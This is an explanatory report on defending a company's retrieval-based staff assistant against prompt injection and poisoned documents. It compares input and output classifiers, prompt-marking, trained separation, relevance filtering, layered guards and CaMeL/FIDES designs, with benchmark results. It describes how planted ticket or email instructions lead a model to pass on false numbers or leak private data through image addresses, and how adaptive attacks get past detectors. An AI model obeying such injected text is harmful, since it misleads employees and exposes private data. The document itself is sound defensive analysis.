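The heating firm could limit the assistant to discussing company procedures and products. It can put this rule in the operator's instructions, have a classifier check each question, or have one check each finished answer. Checking the question takes the least computation because the system can stop before it searches, but it may be hard to tell from the question what the answer will contain.

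Nawal and colleagues tested a filter that read the request and the web page together. It stopped 86.1% of the harmful pairs and none of the 488 harmless ones. When the team replaced each harmful request with a neutral one to summarise the same page, the filter stopped only 35.0%, which shows that its decisions depended mostly on the request.

A filter on finished answers caught most of the harmful ones, but it also misclassified between 21% and 25% of acceptable answers as harmful. The experiment used harmful requests, so the error rate for everyday staff questions is probably lower. The firm would have to measure that rate on its own questions, because it is rarely clear where a topic begins and ends. For example, an employee who asks whether holiday carries over after a long illness wants to know the firm's policy, which is on the wiki, but a classifier could easily mistake the question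 for a request for legal advice.

### Checking the answer against its sources

A support check deals with a different fault, an answer on the right subject that has no basis in the documents. The software splits the answer into separate claims and releases it only if

for every claim c in the answer, at least one retrieved passage d supports c

Suppose the assistant writes that a boiler has a five-year warranty that includes the pump, but the retrieved page mentions only the five years. The claim about the pump fails the check. The software can then delete it, or the assistant can reply that it found no answer about the pump.

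This check is needed even when the model is told to use only the documents. An and colleagues gave models that instruction and five random passages, then asked harmless questions. Any correct answer had to come from the model's memory. Phi-3 Medium answered 28.8% of the questions correctly and Llama 2 70B answered 21.1%, compared with 2.9% for GPT-4o and 1.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If a chatbot answered a question about the firm's own warranty terms from memory, the answer would be a guess.

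The assistant should refuse when no source supports an answer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser point out that this differs from objecting to the request itself. In their test, a model declined a question about causing car crashes because it was dangerous. When random gardening documents were added to the prompt, the model declined again, but only because the documents did not cover the subject. A firm that counts both refusals as safe behaviour could be surprised by an answer when somebody adds a page that covers the subject.

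Refusals also fall on legitimate questions. An and colleagues asked 445 harmless questions for which the search had returned the answer:

| Model | Correct | Refused | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 42.5% | 22.2% | 35.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 65.8% | 0.2% | 34.0% |
| GPT-4o | 70.8% | 4.5% | 24.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.8% | 3.8% | 18.4% |

Gemma refused about 99 questions that it could have answered, because it often wrongly classified the passages as irrelevant. The same error had made it look fairly safe on the harmful questions. Llama 2 7B almost never refused, but a third of its answers were wrong. The firm therefore needs to count refusals and wrong answers separately. An assistant that refuses too often may also lead employees to use a public chatbot, and they could paste the documents into it.

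### Why a supported answer can still be forbidden

Suppose the HR officer asks whether an employee qualifies for extra leave and how to explain it to the employee's manager. The assistant drafts an answer with four claims:

| Claim | Do the documents support it? | May the assistant include it? |
|---|---|---|
| The employee qualifies | Yes | Yes |
| The entitlement is ten days | Yes | Yes |
| The employee is recovering from a hip operation | Yes | No, because it reveals a medical detail |
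| The law would require the same of any employer | No | No, because it is legal advice without a source |

A support check removes the last claim but leaves in the mention of the hip operation, because the personnel file states it explicitly. The permission check allows it too, so only a rule against medical details in answers would keep it out of the officer's email to the manager. The support check would also approve the false bank account from the edited wiki page, because it checks whether the answer matches the retrieved text, not whether that text is true.

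A support check can conflict with a copying guard, because the check works best when the answer stays close to the source's wording, which the guard deletes. If an engineer asks how to shut off the gas, the safest answer may be the manufacturer's instructions, word for word. The firm should get the manufacturer's permission to quote the safety steps in full and exempt them from the guard.

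## How well do filters and model training stop injected instructions?

A support check would not catch the thermostat ticket, because the ticket itself supports the claim that employees should give out the outside phone number. Other defences try to keep the model from following the ticket, or to catch the resulting answer. These defences usually stop the attacks their developers collected for testing, but do much worse against adaptive attackers, who know the defence.

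### Marking retrieved text as data

Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues proposed in 2024, puts markers around the retrieved text and tells the model to treat everything inside them as data. Sandwich prompting repeats the user's question after the retrieved text. Both are easy to add because the developer only edits the prompt, but both rely on the model giving more weight to the operator's wording than to a well-written instruction in the retrieved text.

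Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*, compared the two methods on 694 questions with planted instructions in the accompanying passages. These are the attack success rates, averaged over five styles of attack:

| Model | No defence | Spotlighting | Sandwich prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 87.2% | 74.4% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.5% | 56.6% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 76.5% | 61.2% | 32.6% |

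Spotlighting can look far better than this. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tried both methods on AgentDojo, a standard test for AI agents that use tools. Its fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but attacks adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time against either method. A low attack success rate on a fixed set is therefore weak evidence that spotlighting works, unless the attacks were hard.

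### Training the model to rank its sources

A developer can also train the model to distinguish instructions from data. Wallace and colleagues (2024) introduced the instruction hierarchy, which trains a model on examples where sources of different rank give conflicting instructions, so that it learns to obey the higher-ranking source. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) points out that this requires access to the model's internals. A firm that rents its model has to rely on the vendor's training.

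StruQ is close to the separate slots for instructions and data that Willison once hoped for. It uses special tokens to separate the request from the data in the prompt, and the developer trains the model to follow only the request. SecAlign trains the model to prefer answers that ignore a planted instruction over answers that obey it. In both cases, the separation is only learned behavior and might not hold against an unfamiliar attack.

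Nasr and colleagues found that training a model to ignore injected instructions often fails against adaptive attacks. On AgentDojo, fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model that Meta trained this way, while adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Against StruQ, the adaptive attack worked in every case they tried. They compare this with image recognition, where training on a fixed collection of attacks also failed. Generating new attacks against the model throughout its training helped there, but it protected only against the kinds of attack used.

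### Classifiers that scan questions and documents

A firm can run an injection classifier, like the one EchoLeak bypassed, on the employee's question, the retrieved chunks, or both. Scanning only the question would miss the injection in the thermostat ticket, because the employee's question about how warranty claims work is harmless.

In *Securing LLM-as-a-Service for Small Businesses*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested a support chatbot for an Australian table-sports shop with 250 attacks and 250 harmless customer questions. GenTel-Shield, a ready-made classifier, caught 81.6% of the attacks and flagged about one of the harmless questions. Guard instructions, which told the chatbot's own model how to recognise an attack, caught 99.6% to 100% of the attacks and flagged no harmless questions. But the team had refined these instructions by repeatedly testing them against known attack patterns,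 and it used no adaptive attackers. They warn that the instructions may not work as well on other subjects or against newer attacks.

Documents are harder to scan than questions because many contain legitimate orders. The heating firm's repair manual might tell an engineer to ignore the previous reading and start again, which is good advice about a pressure gauge and a suspicious thing to find in a customer's complaint. To tell the two apart, Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, trained a small model, nokast-secureRAG, to read the question and the retrieved text together. Rai compared it with four other detectors on 659 examples:

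| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword patterns | 68.8% | 12.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 43.7% | 45.9% |
| Prompt-Guard-86M | 90.0% | 69.0% |
| Protect AI's classifier | 88.8% | 7.0% |
| nokast-secureRAG | 99.4% | 2.6% |

Prompt-Guard would be useless at the firm despite catching 90% of the attacks, since it would also flag most of the repair manual.

The result for nokast-secureRAG, published in October 2026, is probably too favourable because the same large model wrote the training and test examples, and some attack templates appear in both sets. Reading the question also helped the detector less than its design suggests. Without the question, it still caught 98.7% of attacks and flagged 3.8% of harmless text. The question mattered more in 120 difficult pairs, where the same sentence was harmless in one document and hostile in another. The detector classified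 both cases correctly in 75% of these pairs, compared with 54% for Protect AI's classifier. Rai did not test the detector against adaptive attackers.

Because real attacks are rare, most alarms would be false even with a false alarm rate of 2.6%. Rai cites a survey of 1.2 billion web addresses that confirmed injected instructions on about 11,700 pages, or roughly one in 100,000. At that frequency, such a detector would flag about 2,600 harmless pages for every hostile one. Strangers' tickets may well contain a higher share of attacks than the web does, but nearly all the flagged tickets would still be ordinary complaints.

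Injection classifiers also miss false statements, so the wiki page with the wrong bank account would pass. When Rai ran the detector on 300 passages from *PoisonedRAG*, which contain invented facts and no instructions, it caught 0.7% of them. The same small model had caught 14.3% before it was trained on injections. Xu and colleagues describe this as a general mismatch, because many defences look for text that stands out while attackers increasingly write poisoned text that is fluent and fits the rest of the corpus.

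Using adaptive attacks, Nasr and colleagues also got past Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor more than 90% of the time, and past a fourth classifier, PIGuard, 71% of the time. They still consider classifiers worth having because these filters are easy to add and stop some careless or opportunistic attacks.

### Dropping text that is off the subject

MINE, which Phan and colleagues published in November 2026, keeps the sentences most relevant to the question and discards the rest, without trying to recognise attacks. The method relies on the assumption that an injected instruction is usually about something else.

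The software cuts the retrieved text at sentence ends into spans of at least 50 characters and computes an embedding for each. It then looks for the set of spans with the highest value of

−½ ln(1 − s²) − 0.4 × V

where s is the cosine similarity between the question and the average of the chosen spans, and V is how widely the spans scatter around that average. The first term rewards relevance, and steeply: it is 0.51 when s is 0.8 but only 0.05 when s is 0.3. The second term penalises a span that is unlike the others. Checking every possible set would take too long, so the software gives each span a weight, improves the weights in 20 steps, and keeps the top five spans for a short text or the top 40 for a long one.

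With Llama 3.1 70B and short passages, MINE cut the average success of fixed attacks from 70.5% to 0.6%. The share of questions answered correctly under attack rose from 39.4% to 91.9% because the model no longer followed the injected instructions. When the passages contained no attack, accuracy barely changed (92.2% with MINE, 92.5% without). Simply ranking the spans by similarity to the question left attack success at 7.6%.

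Unlike Rai, Phan and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the algorithm and all its settings. These are the results with Llama 3.1 70B:

| Defence | Attack success, short passages | Correct answers, short passages | Attack success, long documents | Correct answers, long documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 13.7% | 98.9% | 2.9% |
| Sandwich prompting | 16.3% | 80.0% | 39.8% | 58.5% |
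| Trained detector (INDIRECT-PIA) | 0.0% | 6.2% | 0.0% | 23.2% |
| MINE | 4.8% | 85.5% | 23.2% | 65.1% |

The detector's perfect security score is misleading because the detector removed the text containing the answers along with the attack. MINE offered the best compromise, but nearly a quarter of the attacks on long documents still succeeded. The defence's developers also designed the attack, and outsiders might find a better one.

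For the heating firm, the main weakness is the assumption that hostile text is off-topic. An attacker has to make the ticket resemble a question about warranties to get it retrieved. An instruction to call a certain number about warranty claims is as relevant to that question as anything in the wiki, so MINE would probably keep it. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that poisoned passages with false answers are designed to match the question. Their filter also relies on ordinary sentences and may work poorly on tables and code.

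### Output checks and the three-layer test

An output check inspects the finished answer, so it can work whether the attack came from a question or a document. It fails when a harmful answer looks normal. For example, an answer with the wrong warranty number has the right subject and tone, and the check cannot detect that the number belongs to a stranger. The check also has to finish before the browser displays anything. In SearchLeak, Microsoft's clean-up failed because it finished too late.

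In June 2026, Ahmed and colleagues combined an output check with two earlier defences. The first layer screens the user's question with a list of known attack phrases and a classifier. The second labels each part of the prompt with its source, tells the model which sources outrank others, and scans retrieved chunks for obvious attacks. The third checks whether the answer repeats the operator's instructions, contains harmful material, suggests that the model has accepted a new role, or differs too much from a typical answer.

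They built a collection of 5,080 samples and tested every combination of layers on GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The figures are averages over the three models:

| Layers in use | Attack success | Harmless questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 0.0% |
| Question screening | 44.2% | 5.1% |
| Source ranking and chunk scan | 51.8% | 1.3% |
| Output check | 38.6% | 6.7% |
| Question screening and source ranking | 31.5% | 5.8% |
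| Question screening and output check | 26.7% | 6.9% |
| Source ranking and output check | 22.4% | 7.4% |
| All three | 11.3% | 4.8% |

NeMo Guardrails, an open-source product, let through 35.1% of the attacks and blocked 8.4% of harmless questions. The three layers together added a median delay of 61.2 milliseconds, which an employee would not notice. Question screening took 20.5 milliseconds, source ranking 11.5 and the output check 29.2.

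The layers clearly work better together than alone, but Ahmed and colleagues overstate how much. They claim that the combined effect exceeds the sum of the separate ones. Separately, the layers lowered attack success by 27.2, 19.6 and 32.8 percentage points, which adds up to 79.6, while all three together lowered it by 60.1. A fairer comparison assumes that each layer stops the same share of whatever reaches it:

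71.4% × (44.2 ÷ 71.4) × (51.8 ÷ 71.4) × (38.6 ÷ 71.4) ≈ 17.3%

The measured 11.3% is lower than that, so the layers did complement one another.

The reported 4.8% block rate for harmless questions is harder to believe. Source ranking and the output check together blocked 7.4% of them, and adding a question screen should only increase that. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the drop to fewer injections reaching the output check, but harmless questions contain no injections. A firm should plan for at least 7% of harmless questions to be blocked until it has measured its own rate.

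Another problem is that attacks were scored by much the same criteria that the output check uses to block answers. A leak of the operator's instructions counted as successful if the answer's similarity to those instructions was at least 0.85, and the output check blocks answers at the same threshold. For harmful content, both use the same classifier, Llama Guard 2. The check therefore removes almost exactly the answers that would have counted as successes, and a leak with a similarity of 0.84 would be neither blocked nor counted.

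The final test was also small, with only 284 attacks and 224 harmless questions, because most of the 5,080 samples went into training and tuning. Only 100 of the attacks arrived in documents. Ahmed and colleagues list sources for 2,240 attacks, but their table of attack types contains 2,840, and they do not explain the difference. All three models date from 2023 or 2024, and none of the attackers knew about the defence.

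In the final test, 32 attacks got through. Twelve used wording that the classifier did not recognise, and eight hid an implied instruction in a document, such as a remark suggesting a different style of answer. Seven changed the answer too little to trigger the output check. Ahmed and colleagues say the other five were spread over several messages, even though they describe every test as a single message.

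The heating firm would also have to change how the model ranks its sources. Ahmed and colleagues rank retrieved text above the user, which may suit a public chatbot whose operator wrote all the documents. In the staff assistant, that ranking would put a stranger's ticket above the employee asking the question.

### What 11.3% means over repeated attempts

A stranger who can email one ticket can email ten. If every attempt had the same chance p of success and none affected the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

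1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.113 and n = 10, this gives 1 − 0.887¹⁰ ≈ 0.70. An attacker who tries ten times would then succeed at least once about 70% of the time, even though the system stops almost 89% of individual attacks.

Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be much lower or higher. Ahmed and colleagues set the models to give practically the same output for the same prompt, so repeating a failed attack would achieve nothing. Some goals are also harder to reach than others. If 11.3% of an attacker's possible goals always succeeded and the rest never did, ten attempts at one goal would still succeed only 11.3% of the time. But the formula gives too low a number when an attacker learns from each failure, because later attempts are then more likely to succeed.

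Published tests of Anthropic's Claude models make it possible to compare the formula with measurements. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026):

| Model | Success at one attempt | Attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
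|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The measured rate was always lower than the formula predicted, most likely because some targets kept resisting. But attackers who failed against Opus 4.5 on the first attempt usually succeeded by the hundredth. A firm that looks only at the 4.7% first-attempt rate would badly underestimate the risk from someone who keeps trying.

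### How much weight do the adaptive attacks deserve?

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defences, some of which were designed to stop harmful requests from users rather than injections. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, whereas the developers of most had reported attack success rates near zero.

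These rates describe a determined attacker with a large computing budget who can revise an attack many times, not the chance that a single hostile ticket succeeds. In the tests of classifiers, the attacker also received the detector's confidence score after each try. A stranger who emails the heating firm doesn't get that score and usually cannot see the assistant's answers. A disloyal employee can see the answers, and so can a customer if the firm lets the assistant reply to tickets.

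Secrecy offers only limited protection, however. The team also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants, who had limited information about the defences but still broke every one they faced. On a subset of the tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded 100% of the time. A firm that relies on an automated security test may therefore miss attacks that people would find.

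The defences that failed were research prototypes and products from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since built stronger attackers of their own. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that OpenAI trained an automated attacker called GPT-Red through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. This is closer to the continual training that worked for image recognition than to training on a fixed list of attacks. Phan and colleagues also partly answered Nasr and colleagues' point by testing MINE against an informed attacker, but the attack success rate of 23.2% on long documents supports that point as much as it answers it.

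### Do newer models change the picture?

The models themselves have become much harder to attack. The security firm Gray Swan runs a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, and Anthropic published the results in the system card for Opus 5, the technical report that accompanied the model in July 2026. They show how often an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts:

| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts |
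|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |

The Decoder gives only an older result for Google. In the Gray Swan test that included Opus 4.5, attack success rates against Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 were as high as 92%, but this is weak evidence about Google's current models.

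OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 produced different numbers. In a 3 August update, OpenAI reported that GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded about 0.05% of the time against Sol. Indirect attacks, which arrived in emails, web pages, files and similar material, succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Sol was slightly the weakest of the three in OpenAI's indirect tests but the strongest in Gray Swan's, as Schneier on Security reports, so a firm cannot safely choose between models based on one vendor's percentage.

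Both companies have since released newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings. The same is true of injection tests.

How often injection succeeds can depend more on the setting than on the model. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment all failed. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, the success rate by the 200th attempt was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A staff assistant that searches tickets and writes answers doesn't closely resemble either test, so the firm would have to run attacks on its own system to learn its rate.

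Without filters, the models Ahmed and colleagues tested followed 71.4% of the attacks, so the filters had many to stop. With a model that already resists nearly all single attempts, the same filters would prevent fewer successful attacks but still block at least as many harmless questions. The firm should measure attack success and blocked questions with each filter on and off, using the model it intends to run.

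Filters can still help a strong model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, in 129 test scenarios, attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded 3.7% of the time without added safeguards and never with them. That is too few scenarios to distinguish a true success rate of zero from one of 1% or 2%. One of the two safeguards scans incoming text for hidden instructions. The other blocks dangerous actions before the agent carries them out, so it can prevent harm even when the scan and the model have both failed.

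## What limits the harm when an injection succeeds?

Even the most resistant model in Gray Swan's tests sometimes followed an injected instruction, so the heating firm should assume that its assistant will too. The harm then depends on what the assistant can read, what it can do and where its output can go. The firm can limit all three without recognising the attack.

### The three ingredients of data theft

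An injection can steal data when a system combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and an outbound channel. Willison (2025) warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that any assistant with all three is easy to exploit. The attacker places instructions in the untrusted content, which can make the assistant send private data to the attacker through the outbound channel.

The staff assistant has all three ingredients if it searches tickets and personnel files for an HR officer and displays images from outside websites. A hostile ticket could tell the model to put an employee's diagnosis in the address of an image, and the officer's browser would send it to the attacker. Removing any one ingredient breaks this chain:

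| What the firm removes | What happens to the attack | What the firm loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content: tickets leave the HR officers' search | The instruction never reaches the prompt | HR officers cannot ask about customers' complaints |
| Private data: personnel files leave the index | The model may follow the ticket, but it has no diagnosis to steal | HR officers must look things up themselves |
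| Outbound channel: the assistant shows no outside images or links | The diagnosis goes no further than the officer's screen | Pictures and clickable links to suppliers' sites |

Taking tickets out of the HR officers' search disrupts the firm's work least, because HR officers seldom need them. Separating the sources doesn't work for support staff, because a single ticket contains both a customer's private details and a stranger's words. For support staff, the firm has to close the outbound channel.

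These measures prevent only data theft. The thermostat ticket with the false warranty number works without private data or an outbound channel, because the employee reads the number and passes it on.

### Keeping outsiders' text out of the search

Microsoft's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026) describes a setting that stops Copilot from citing, summarising or drawing on emails from outside the organisation. Employees still receive these emails and can read them. The setting entered public preview in June 2026 and is off by default, so an administrator has to turn it on.

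The setting checks the sender's domain, the part of the address after the @ sign, against the organisation's own list and ignores the email's content (Asböck, 2026, *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*). Attackers therefore can't get past it with clever wording, as EchoLeak got past Microsoft's classifier. The setting should block the emails that opened EchoLeak and ReLeak. It would not stop an email from a colleague's hijacked account, and probably not a hostile email that a colleague had forwarded. It also would not have helped against Reprompt and SearchLeak, which began with a link.

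An administrator can stop Microsoft 365 Copilot from processing external email. In a test described in *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026), Copilot could no longer find a message from Google that was still in the inbox. The setting also hides emails from Copilot that arrived before the administrator turned it on, so the same question can get a different answer afterwards. It treats a sister company as external if that company has its own Microsoft 365 organisation, even when the two have formally linked their systems. A business that works mainly with outside suppliers would lose much of what makes the assistant useful, but it could apply the setting only to selected employees, such as executives, whom attackers are more likely to target.

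In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) planned the control's general release for July. It later moved the date to January 2027 and then, in November, to June 2027. When Cato published ReLeak in December, a relevant control was therefore available to customers only as a preview, which an administrator had to find and switch on. A change to such a policy can take up to four hours to reach Copilot, according to Microsoft's documentation, so the setting is poorly suited to emergencies.

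### Limiting what the assistant can read and do

Copilot runs each prompt with the permissions of the person who asks. A firm that builds its own assistant may find it easier to use a service account, which belongs to the software and can open every document. If the permission filter then fails, or an injected instruction triggers a new search that bypasses it, the attacker can reach the whole corpus. If the assistant runs with the user's permissions instead, a hostile ticket that a warehouse worker retrieves cannot give the attacker access to personnel files that the worker is not allowed to open.

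This limit is only as tight as the user's access, which may be very wide for an executive. The assistant can work with less access than the user has. For example, an HR officer who asks about the holiday rules needs only the wiki, so the firm could leave the personnel files out of a search until the officer selects them.

Restricting a chatbot's tools also limits the harm from a successful injection. The software company Red Hat recommends a fixed list of permitted tools that each accept only narrowly defined inputs and check authorisation themselves. A tool that takes an order number and returns a delivery date exposes little to an attacker, while one that runs any database query may expose the whole database. A tool that only drafts emails is also much safer than one that sends them.

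### Closing the outbound channels

Willison observes that vendors usually fix data-theft flaws by closing the channel the researchers used. In a product as large as Copilot, that has meant finding overlooked channels one at a time. The heating firm can be stricter because its assistant needs fewer channels. The firm can show answers as plain text without images and have ordinary software create source links from document numbers, so that the model never writes a web address. It can also block the assistant's server from contacting any outside address except the model provider's.

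Some channels have to stay open for the assistant to do its job. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a system allowed to send email, where an injected instruction can still leak data in a plausible-looking message. The firm then needs either a rule about which data may go to which recipient or a person to check outgoing messages.

### Asking a person first

Asking an employee to confirm a consequential action, such as a payment or an outgoing email, protects less than it seems to, because people who approve the same kind of request all day stop reading it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, warn of confirmation fatigue and of attackers who persuade the user to approve. Even experts are vulnerable when tired. Willison mentions the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

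Suppose a support employee confirms 50 emails a day and one in 10,000 is hostile. On average, the employee will work 200 days before seeing one that should be refused.

Asking the user to confirm an action works better if the request shows the actual recipient and text. The model's description is less reliable because the injection may have influenced it too. Requests should also be rare. To ask only when it matters, the software has to track where each piece of data came from so that it can tell which actions an outsider's text could have affected.

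### Separating the model that plans from the model that reads

Willison proposed the dual-model pattern in April 2023. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. The software stores the quarantined model's output under a name, such as "email summary 1", and the privileged model can use that name to have the output displayed without reading it.

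An instruction in an email therefore cannot make the system use a tool, but it can still corrupt the data that a tool receives. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model looks up the address, but a line planted in the notes makes it return the attacker's address instead. The system then follows the steps the user wanted but sends the document to the attacker. Researchers at Google DeepMind identified this flaw in 2025 and proposed CaMeL to fix it (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*).

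### One request through CaMeL

CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning") tags every value with where it came from and who may read it.

Suppose a support employee asks the assistant to find the customer's address in the latest ticket and email the customer that the engineer will come on Tuesday. The privileged model sees this request and a list of tools, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program one step at a time:

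| Step | What happens | What the interpreter records or decides |
|---|---|---|
| Get the latest ticket | The ticket tool returns the text, which the privileged model never sees | The text came from an outsider |
| Find the customer's address | The quarantined model reads the ticket and must return an email address | The address comes from the ticket, so it is untrusted too |
| Send the message | A policy checks the recipient before the email tool runs | The recipient is untrusted, so the interpreter refuses or asks the employee |

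*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the policy as a small function that takes the tool, its inputs and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny". An instruction in the ticket to email every other ticket to a stranger has no effect, because the program has no such step and the quarantined model cannot add one. If the ticket makes the quarantined model return a stranger's address, the policy stops the email.

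A legitimate ticket triggers the same check, since its address also came from an outsider. The firm could reduce confirmations by allowing any address that matches the customer database. Somebody has to write and maintain such rules, which Willison considers one of the design's main burdens.

Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL by checking the whole program before it runs. If a plan would, for instance, disconnect a computer from the network without the required approval, their software can reject it and have the privileged model repair it. The software may also reject some safe plans, because it simplifies loops to analyse them.

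### What CaMeL achieves and what it costs

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the banking part of AgentDojo, with 16 tasks that each model attempted three times. The attack figures include only the runs that finished:

| Policies | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| Off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
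| On | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| On | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

Separating the two models stopped nearly all of these attacks. The policies stopped the rest, but the system then completed only about half as many tasks. Many banking tasks require the agent to act on an untrusted file, for example by paying a bill, and a strict policy forbids that. The 37.5% completion rate is based on only 16 different tasks, so it is uncertain by about 27 percentage points either way. *AttriGuard* (2026) reports a similar result for CaMeL with Gemini 2.5: no successful attacks and 38.04% of tasks completed. Both papers present competing designs, so their researchers had little reason to tune CaMeL.

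*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) gives a strong reason to keep the policies on, even though a firm might conclude from the table that it can leave them off. The paper's attacks falsify data instead of giving orders, and they succeeded in 25.0% of attempts against CaMeL without policies, compared with 49.1% against an undefended agent. The researchers also found that CaMeL's published code dropped the untrusted tag when the quarantined model extracted a value, so the policies did not always apply when the firm would need them.

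Garby and colleagues found another such gap. Inserting an untrusted value into a longer text made the result count as trusted, and an assistant could easily do this when writing an email. These faults are in the code rather than the idea, but they still affect any firm that installs the code.

Their own system, Randori, runs on an interpreter with machine-checked security proofs. With policies on, it completed 36 of 48 tasks with GPT-5.2, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded across three models. It completes more tasks partly because its plan can approve particular untrusted data in advance. Both successful attacks exploited this advance approval. The user had told the agent to read a file and make whatever payment was specified in it, and the attacker had replaced the file. If the user has asked the system to trust a file, recording where data came from doesn't help it distinguish a genuine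 bill from a false one.

CaMeL is also much slower than simple filters. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes this to the extra work of writing a program, rewriting it after errors and calling the quarantined model.

The protection can fail when several agents work together, even if each runs CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had one agent fetch job applicants' details from a database, a second summarise them, and a third send the summary to a colleague. An instruction planted in the database ended up in the summary. The third agent received the summary as part of its request, treated all of it as trusted, and also emailed the details to an outsider.

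In their wider test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent. The rate fell to 0.0% when the agents passed instructions to one another separately from untrusted data. This version completed fewer tasks, but the loss was modest with the strongest models.

### FIDES

Microsoft's researchers designed FIDES to be less rigid. Its planning model chooses one step at a time and can read trusted results, while the software hides untrusted ones behind names. Every piece of data has a label for trust and a label for its permitted readers. When the software combines two pieces, x and y, only people who may read both may read the result:

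readers(x + y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If an answer draws on a wiki page that every employee may read and a personnel file that only HR officers may read, then only HR officers may read the answer. The software emails it only if every recipient is an HR officer. A second rule blocks consequential actions, such as payments, if untrusted text influenced them.

Applied strictly, the second rule would prevent the assistant from creating a calendar entry when an email asks for a meeting. FIDES therefore allows the quarantined model to report whether the email requests a meeting, but only as "yes" or "no". The planning model can safely read this answer because it cannot contain an instruction. A hostile email could still cause a false "yes" and lead the assistant to create an unwanted calendar entry.

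Costa and colleagues tested FIDES, without these restricted replies, on all four parts of AgentDojo. The table shows the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody attacked, and the researchers' own count of successful injections in a separate test:

| System | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
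| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent with policies. A firm deciding whether to adopt FIDES would compare it with the unprotected agent, which completed 84% of tasks on average, while FIDES completed 50%. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with policies grew to 16 points. Both models date from 2024, so FIDES would probably lose fewer tasks with a current one.

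The result of zero depends on correct labels. The researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, but a real firm doesn't know which types its attackers will use. If the heating firm labelled its wiki as trusted because employees write it, FIDES would allow a payment to the false bank account.

FIDES also controls only the direct movement of data. For example, if the assistant emailed customers only when they were behind on their payments, anyone who saw that a customer had been sent an email could infer that the customer was behind.

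### The false answer remains

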